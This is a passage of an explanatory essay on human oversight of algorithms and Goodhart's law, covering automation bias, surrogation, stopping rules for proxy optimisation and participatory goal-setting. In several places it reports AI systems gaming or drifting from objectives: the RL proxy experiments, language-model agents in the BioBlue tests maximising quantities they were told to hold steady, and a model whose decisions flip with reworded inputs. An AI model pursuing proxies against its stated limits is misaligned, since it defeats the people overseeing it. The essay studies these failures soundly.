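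The researchers used a checklist to score each deferral for specific detail and for an explanation of why the model could not decide. They counted a deferral as empty if it scored below 0.3 out of 1 on either. One empty deferral cited only the "complexity of the situation", unnamed risk factors and a possible need for more information, so a reviewer would have to start the case from the beginning.

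Under normal conditions, 27 per cent of the deferrals were empty. In a second arrangement, fixed rules handled the clearest cases instead of the model. One rule, for example, declined any case with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions warning. Another deferred any case whose file was less than 15 per cent complete and cited the exact figure. Further checks rejected very short or repetitive reasoning. The share of empty deferrals fell to 7 per cent, and the share of correct decisions rose from 42 to 91 per cent.

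These figures overstate the improvement. The researchers automatically gave a perfect score to every deferral written by a fixed rule. About 41 per cent of the deferrals that the model still wrote were empty, so the rules did not improve the model's own deferrals. The fall in empty deferrals from 27 to 7 per cent was not statistically significant, because the model had deferred few cases. The reported uncertainty suggests about ten deferrals, so the 27 per cent would represent about three empty ones. The difference was significant only when the researchers removed information from the files, where it was 45 per cent against 9. The accuracy comparison also favoured the fixed rules, because the answer key came from rules based on the same risk scores, warnings and completeness figures.

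The checklist is also a proxy, and it is easy to satisfy. The empty deferral about complexity scored 0.25 for specific detail: 0.15 for mentioning risk and 0.10 for being longer than 30 words. Adding a word such as "specifically" would have raised the score to 0.35 and made the deferral acceptable without telling the reviewer anything more. No human reviewer took part in the study, so it doesn't show whether higher-scoring referrals lead to better decisions. A direct test would give reviewers both higher- and lower-scoring referrals and compare their accuracy and speed.

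One result does suggest a risk for reviewers who rely on the model to choose their cases, because whether a case reaches them could depend on how it was written. When the researchers reversed the order of the information and softened the wording, without changing any number, the model changed its decision in a third of the cases. With the fixed rules in place, it still did so in 26 per cent.

### Zillow: overriding upwards

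Research on automation bias focuses on people who trust an algorithm too much. People can also make a mistake more expensive by departing from an algorithm's advice, as may have happened at the American property company Zillow.

Zillow's home-buying business, launched in 2018, used software to estimate what a house would sell for in a few months. The company used these estimates to buy houses, which it then repaired and resold. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. In November it told shareholders that it had paid more for many houses than it now expected to sell them for, wrote down their value by $304 million and announced that it would close the business. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

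Shareholders who sued the company in a federal court in Seattle give another account. They allege that managers added increases called "overlays" to the prices the software calculated so that they could buy more houses, and misled investors about why the business seemed to be succeeding. In 2022 the judge allowed part of the lawsuit to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

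Such an increase matters a great deal in a business with thin margins. Suppose the software expects to resell a house for $400,000 and recommends an offer of $380,000, which leaves $20,000 for repairs, fees and profit. An overlay of 4 per cent raises the offer to $395,200 and leaves only $4,800. Sellers are also most likely to accept when the software has overestimated a house's value, so the company buys too many houses it has overvalued. Higher offers worsen this effect, which is a form of regressional Goodhart.

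Both accounts can be true, because a poor forecast and an overlay would add to the same loss. If the allegations are right, the people in charge had full authority to override the software and used that authority to increase the number of purchases, a proxy that was easier to raise than profit. None of the five abilities in Article 14 would have prevented this, because managers can understand a system perfectly well and still override it to increase purchases.

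### When oversight has helped, and proving it beforehand

The clearest gains in experiments come when people are better than the algorithm at the task, as with the pictures of birds. Outside the laboratory, the Citigroup trader caught the mistaken order because a separate calculation contradicted it. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. These cases suggest that an overseer needs relevant skill, information that does not come from the system under review, and no reason to prefer the wrong answer. Beck's experiment suggests that disagreeing should also take little effort. Nobody has tested these conditions together, and each has much less evidence behind it than the general finding that overseers often fail.

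Green proposes that an agency wanting to use an algorithm should first have to justify using one at all for that decision. It would then have to show evidence, rather than presume, that the people overseeing the algorithm can do what the agency expects of them. The public or its representatives would review this justification and have to approve it before the agency could start. Green calls this institutional oversight because it moves responsibility from the individual official to the institution that chose the system.

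One objection is that a small agency may be unable to afford such trials, so its officials will go on deciding without help, perhaps badly. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually do better with an AI than alone, so a strict test could block a real improvement. Green's standard would have to compare the proposed arrangement with the agency's present decisions, not with perfection. His proposal also concerns governments, whereas landlords, hotels and trading firms do not have to justify software to a public body before installing it, except under rules specific to their industries.

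An agency could measure an overseer's performance the way airports measure that of baggage screeners. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and records how many the screener notices, which gives d. The number of harmless bags that the screener stops gives f. The agency could plant known errors among an algorithm's outputs before it adopts the system and at intervals afterwards. However, the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and designers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

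## The argument for human judgement, and proposals for setting the objective

Planting errors to see whether an overseer notices them does not test whether anyone would notice that a correct output serves the wrong objective. For example, a hotel's software can accurately find the most profitable rate while rooms across the city become too expensive. The main argument for keeping people in charge of algorithms concerns this kind of mistake and has four premises.

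1. Every measurable objective leaves out something that matters.
2. Strong optimisation can turn the omission into harm.
3. People can see what is missing, because they can look beyond the measure.
4. They have the power and the incentive to act on what they see.

If all four claims are true, people should keep the authority to change or suspend an objective. The claims about measures hold up fairly well, but the claims about people are weaker, and the conclusion depends equally on both.

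### What measures leave out, and how often it matters

The claim about omissions is false for games. The rules of chess define winning, so a program that counts its wins is measuring the goal itself. Neth describes several ways a proxy can fall short outside games. It may ignore some features that matter, as a step count ignores sleep. It may include them all but weigh them wrongly, as a school ranking does if it gives attendance the same weight as learning. Or it may measure something else that tends to accompany the goal, as high catch rates once accompanied abundant cod.

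Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and Neth's conditions show when maximising an incomplete proxy must end badly, but not how often that happens. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the frequency in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program has to cross. They gave each world a true reward and built proxies by mixing it with another random reward in different proportions, then optimised each proxy harder and harder and recorded the true reward. The experiments produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments the true reward rose and then fell, and in the rest it typically kept rising.

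So "can" is more accurate than "will" in the premise. The figure does not carry over to fisheries or markets, because the simulated worlds contained no people who could learn the rules and exploit them, and nobody had chosen the proxies carefully. Karwowski and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof that no nontrivial proxy reward is guaranteed to be safe from exploitation.

### Whether people can see what is missing

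Managers often come to treat a measure as the goal itself, a mistake that accounting researchers call surrogation. A manager who has to improve customer satisfaction, for example, may begin to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Bill Tayler, who helped coin the term, and Michael Harris have argued that this happened at the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by how many products it sold to each customer. Staff opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for.

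In experiments by Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Tayler, managers tended to choose whatever raised the measure, even when this worked against the strategy behind it. Paying them by the measure strengthened the tendency. But it persisted when the researchers removed the payment, and even when raising the measure cost the managers money, so greed cannot be the whole explanation. A later study found that showing managers a measure is enough to produce the tendency. This is awkward for human oversight, because overseers are usually given a screen full of measures.

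Surrogation may not always be a mistake for the company. A field study of 27 managers suggested that senior executives designed performance dashboards so that their staff would treat the measures as the strategy. The staff believed this improved results. It may well do so while the measures are good, but it leaves the company with fewer people who would notice if the measures stopped being good.

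The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, usually a number. Then "the simplified version takes over", as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on holiday in Europe with one of his relatives. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily step goals.

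A manager who confuses a survey score with satisfaction still wants satisfied customers, and a colleague could point out the error, but a person whose values have changed may see no error to correct. Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable to this change because clear, simple statements of value have an advantage in private reasoning and in justifying decisions to others. In a budget meeting, "visits rose by 8 per cent" is usually more persuasive than "the museum has become less interesting". Nguyen also objects that people who adopt a ready-made metric take their values "off the rack" and stop adjusting them in light of their own experience.

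This is a strong objection to the claim that people in general can see what a measure misses. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that people who experience the goal directly, and aren't scored on the proxy, are best placed to notice when the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Nguyen's relative saw at once what the step counts were doing to the holiday, because she wasn't counting steps. Newfoundland's inshore fishers noticed the cod declining while offshore catch rates stayed high.

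### Whether they have the power and the incentive

These people seldom control the measure. According to the abstract for a talk by C. Thi Nguyen (Ohio State University, *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*), metrics usually serve "the interests of some external force", such as a large institution that needs to manage people. An organisation that chose a metric because it was useful has little reason to look for what the metric omits, and may have a strong reason not to, as with the carbon standards bodies that earn a fee on each credit.

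Economists call it capture when officials who should serve the public come to serve the interests they oversee, as Canada's fisheries minister arguably did by delaying cuts to the cod quota. Firms can also discourage criticism of their own measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that their paper stalled because it named YouTube, which Google owns, among the platforms that maximise clicks and watch time. One of them worked at Google during part of the project. They say some of the main reviewers at Google would have accepted the same passage if it had named only other platforms. Only their account is public, but a firm's incentive to discourage such criticism is clear.

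The premises about seeing and acting can therefore be true of different people but not of any one person. The inshore fishers saw the problem but could not change the quota, and the minister who could change it had reasons to wait. Anyone arguing for human judgement has to specify whose judgement they mean.

### Are people too inconsistent?

Even people who see the omission and want to correct it may judge too inconsistently to help. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical formulas usually predict at least as well as trained clinicians, and later research has largely supported him. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a person's answer may vary with fatigue or the previous case.

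But consistency can make things worse if the formula has the wrong aim. Suppose a formula sets each of 100 quotas 10 tonnes too high because it omits something, while a manager is right on average but typically sets each quota about 15 tonnes too high or too low. The formula is usually closer on any single quota, but the total matters more for a fish stock. Over all 100 quotas, the formula allows 1,000 tonnes too many, whereas the manager's errors largely cancel and leave a typical total error of about 150 tonnes.

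The manager's advantage disappears if the errors are all in the same direction, as they are when every minister prefers a higher quota. The objection is therefore strong against people who adjust individual outputs, and the experiments on overseers support it. It is much weaker against people who choose the formula and revise it from time to time, because someone has to decide what the formula should aim for, however consistent it is. Some algorithms are also inconsistent, including the language model that handled invented banking cases.

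### Optimising less

If people cannot be sure of noticing what a proxy leaves out, one remedy is to optimise it less strongly. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their explanation of why the true reward falls. They represent each way of behaving as a point in a many-dimensional space, according to how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem. Each reward is a direction in this space, and a program earns more by moving further in that direction.

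1. A program that starts inside the solid moves straight in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too.
2. At a face the program cannot go straight on, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest.
3. As it meets further faces, it moves at a wider angle to the proxy's own direction, and the proxy rises more slowly for the distance covered.
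4. Eventually the program may be moving at more than 90 degrees to the true reward, which then falls.

Suppose the designer believes that the proxy and the true reward differ by an angle of at most θ. If the program is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at worst φ + θ. This stays below 90 degrees only while

cos φ > sin θ.

The proxy rises at cos φ times its full rate, so the designer should stop training once the rate falls below sin θ times the full rate. This threshold is half the full rate if θ is 30 degrees, and about 17 per cent of it if θ is 10 degrees.

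The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. It stops as soon as continuing might worsen the result for any goal within the angle, and about four-fifths of the original experiments had no fall to prevent. More seriously, somebody has to supply the angle, θ. A designer who sets it too low may, in the worst case, do as much harm as one with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that experts could help to estimate θ by judging the true reward directly, so the method still relies on people to see what the proxy omits.

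Neth discusses a looser version, which he calls "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can, pursue it until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires no angle, but people must notice the decline in time, which is often hard. An organisation may also have legal or institutional reasons to carry on. Stopping can take seconds for a trading desk, or years for governments that must renegotiate a fishing treaty.

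Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for aiming at a good enough result, lowers the pressure to optimise from the start. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly as meeting several thresholds at once, without trading one off against another or pushing any single objective to an extreme.

The earlier example of happiness (x) and beauty (y), with the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, shows why several thresholds matter. A target of 3 for happiness alone removes the reason to sacrifice beauty, since the state (3, 3) is within budget, but it doesn't protect beauty, since (3, 0) also meets the target. Targets of 3 for both protect beauty and use only 16 of the 20 units of resources. Targets of 3.5 for both would need about 22.6 units, which exceeds the budget.

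The main weakness of satisficing is that a threshold protects only what people can measure well enough to set one for. People also have to choose levels that are sufficient and attainable, and they may disagree about what is sufficient. Language-model agents may not reliably follow instructions to satisfice, since some models in the BioBlue tests drifted into maximising quantities they were supposed to hold steady.

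### Using better measures, or several

Another response to a bad proxy is to find one that follows the goal more closely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that even a very high correlation can be poor protection. In their model the score M is the goal G plus an error ξ,

M = G + ξ,

and people select the options with the highest scores. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the error is extremely large.

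Suppose the goal, G, ranges from 0 to 1 and only options that score above a threshold pass. The table shows how many times more likely the best possible option (G = 1) is to pass than the worst (G = 0).

| Bar | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 4 | 43 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

The bell curve here has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error exceeds x with probability e^(−2x), and the power-law error does so with probability 1/x⁴ once x is above 1. With bell-curve errors, raising the selection threshold keeps improving the selection. With exponential errors, raising it stops helping but does no harm, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, which good and bad options are almost equally likely to have. As the threshold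 rises, the average goal value of the selected options first increases and then falls back to what people would get by choosing at random. This is strong Goodhart, in which being more selective eventually does harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective people can safely be when errors have heavy tails like these. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, choosing less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are rough and depend on the goal as well as the error. In another example, where the goal also had a heavy tail and the measure was very accurate, harm began only when people selected about the top one in four million.

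Heavy-tailed errors may be especially likely when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever he or she has already seen. The measure was correct except that it underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539 on the goal. They don't treat this toy example as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows how a program could pass a test on past data and then do badly once people start using it.

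Their main theorems assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. In the case they call benign, goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising as the bar rises, even though scores become less and less useful for telling the top options apart.

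They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal towards its minimum. For a high bar m, the average goal is roughly proportional to

1/m^(b−1),

where a larger b means a lighter tail. Raising the bar tenfold cuts the goal to about a hundredth of its previous level if b is 3, and to about a thousandth if b is 4. Making extreme errors rarer therefore makes the outcome worse in this example. It is a single artificial case, but it undermines the simple advice to look for a measure with fewer extreme errors. How the errors are related to the goal matters too.

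The strongest objection to relying on better measures is that designers rarely know how often a measure is very wrong. A good correlation with the goal in ordinary cases does not show this. Designers would have to compare the measure with the goal in extreme cases, which are rare, and the goal is hard to measure, which is why they are using a proxy.

Using several measures can help if their errors differ. Averaging four measures whose errors are unrelated and equally large halves the error. In the surrogation experiments, paying managers by several measures instead of one also weakened the extra effect of payment. But averaging cannot restore something that all the measures omit, and Majka and El-Mhamdi mention combining measures only as a subject for future work.

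Designers could also change the measure as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, if Compactness holds and everything else stays fixed, a proxy that always tracks the features that currently matter most and least will lead to the best attainable state. Neth objects that this method requires people to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

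### Letting those affected define the objective

Even a better measure reflects somebody's view of what matters. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) examine who gets to decide what matters when a program learns to manage a fishery or recommend climate policies, and they distinguish three kinds of power in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*.

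| Kind of power | What its holder controls | Example from a fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | The reward, and how officials apply the result | The program maximises the total catch and gives no weight to predators. |
| Agenda-setting | Which rewards and simulated environments are open for discussion | Officials compare several catch targets but never consider a reward for steady employment. |
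| World-making | What everybody takes for granted about the system | The program sees one stock, not an ecosystem, and can set an annual quota but cannot close an area for a season. |

A fishing community could get the reward it argued for and still lose out because the simulator contains only one species. In a climate example that Chapman and colleagues discuss, a program chooses between a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and the protection of nature. It can't choose a ban on new coal mines unless someone has included that option. A technology company that supplies the software has a financial interest in which taxes and subsidies are among the options, and may influence the policy even if elected officials make the final choice.

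Chapman and colleagues make three recommendations. Designers should involve the people who depend on the resource, through interviews, group discussions, surveys and maps that local people help to draw. Affected groups should also be able to audit the program. Governments should avoid proprietary software and require open data, open code and records of how developers trained and adjusted the program. Lawyers should establish in advance who is responsible for harm. In a negligence case, a claimant normally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer could reply that the program learned its policy from its environment and that nobody could have foreseen the result.

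Participation lets people like the inshore fishers point out what the official measure misses. The strongest objection is that the people affected have their own interests, which often conflict. Newfoundland's inshore and offshore crews competed for the same cod, and the countries that overfish mackerel are also affected by the condition of the stock. Participation also leaves out people who may want to fish in 30 years. Somebody still has to decide who takes part and how much each group counts, which is another kind of agenda-setting power.

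It also matters whether participants decide anything. In a further experiment by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, managers who helped select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measure, but those who only discussed it did not seem to benefit in the same way. If this holds outside companies, a consultation that leaves the choice of objective to officials may achieve little.

Published code lets outsiders notice that a species is missing or a reward is biased, but it also lets a carbon developer work out which forest will earn the most credits. And reading the code is not enough to understand why a neural network produced a particular quota. Chapman and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that most environmental uses of reinforcement learning were still proposals, so they could not report how their recommendations work in practice.

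### Setting limits outside the objective

A society can limit what anyone may do in pursuit of an objective instead of trying to perfect the objective. O'Neill and colleagues argue for such limits because, in their view, AI has an "economic alignment problem". Researchers try to make AI systems act on human values, but companies develop those systems in an economy that rewards growth and profit. O'Neill and colleagues reason that if the economy is out of line with human well-being and a stable environment, AI that develops within it probably will be too.

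As an alternative, they propose the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks a social foundation, the minimum people need in areas such as health, education and employment. Its outer ring marks an ecological ceiling of planetary boundaries, the estimated safe limits for climate change, water use and other pressures on the Earth. The aim is to stay between the rings on every dimension, which is satisficing with many thresholds. According to O'Neill and colleagues, humanity has already crossed seven of the nine boundaries, while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs.

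They illustrate this with a hypothetical future in which AI improves health and education but worsens employment and equality. It also reduces pressure on land while increasing water use and climate change. A single total could hide these losses, whereas the Doughnut shows each gain and loss separately. O'Neill and colleagues suggest using it to put into practice the Earth alignment principle, which Owen Gaffney and others proposed in 2025. Under this principle, the development and use of AI should "promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind", but the principle itself includes no way to measure that goal.

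Resource caps would enforce the outer ring. A government could limit the energy that data centres use, or give developers a "compute budget", a maximum amount of computation. Caps are meant to prevent rebound, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use. For example, if a data centre halves the energy it needs for each request but then handles three times as many requests, its energy use rises by half. The alternative is a tax equal to the cost of the environmental damage, which lets people keep using a resource when the benefit is worth the price but, unlike a cap, doesn't guarantee a limit on total use.

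*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), a report that Google DeepMind helped to fund, describes AI's long-run effect on emissions as contested. Some analyses find possible benefits for the climate if governments provide investment and suitable policies. Others forecast that rebound will outweigh the gains in efficiency.

The case for growth is stronger than O'Neill and colleagues' account of it. They concentrate on "effective accelerationism", a Silicon Valley movement which holds that everything good comes from growth and that free markets should guide technology. A more moderate defender would say that growth has helped to pay for medicine, schools and cleaner energy, and that people in poor countries still need much more of all three. A growing economy also makes it easier to help some people without taking from others. Britain roughly halved its greenhouse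 gas emissions between 1990 and 2022 while its economy grew by more than three-quarters, although the emissions figure leaves out those from making the goods it imports.

Part of this is compatible with the Doughnut, whose inner ring requires more production where people lack necessities. Critics of growth mainly object to pursuing it in wealthy countries. The dispute is whether rich economies can keep growing while their environmental damage falls fast enough, which O'Neill and colleagues think is unlikely. They offer no experiment or model to show that an AI system would adopt growth as a goal because it came from a growth-oriented economy. It is easier to believe that such an economy affects developers, since companies racing for profit have less time for safety. But removing the profit motive would not remove other short-sighted incentives, such as a government's wish to protect jobs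 in the cod fishery.

A cap is also a proxy. A limit on data centres' electricity use is a proxy for environmental damage, and a company can stay within it by using dirtier power or by building in another country. A compute budget may go out of date quickly. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the smallest language model able to reach a given score on a standard test halved in size about every three months between 2022 and 2024. The same budget would therefore allow steadily more capable systems. Companies might also lobby for exemptions similar to California's forest credits, which polluters can buy to exceed the state's emissions limit.

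A cap on resources is justified when using them does damage outside the model, for example by warming the climate, but it doesn't protect the other things that the objective omits, which need limits of their own. In the happiness and beauty example, if a cap halves the budget from 20 to 10, a program that maximises happiness still drives beauty to 0, and happiness reaches only log₂ 9, or about 3.17. Total value is then lower than without the cap. If the rule is instead that beauty may not fall below 3, and the budget stays at 20, happiness reaches about 3.58 and the total 6.58, close to the best attainable.

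Somebody therefore has to watch for what the limits fail to cover and revise the limits. O'Neill and colleagues would give this task to the public, through citizens' assemblies and other deliberation about how much is enough. They also suggest that a future AI might understand people's needs better than present institutions do, and could offer a range of policies for citizens to vote on. The AI's estimate of those needs would be another proxy, and whoever designed the system would have power over which policies reached the vote.
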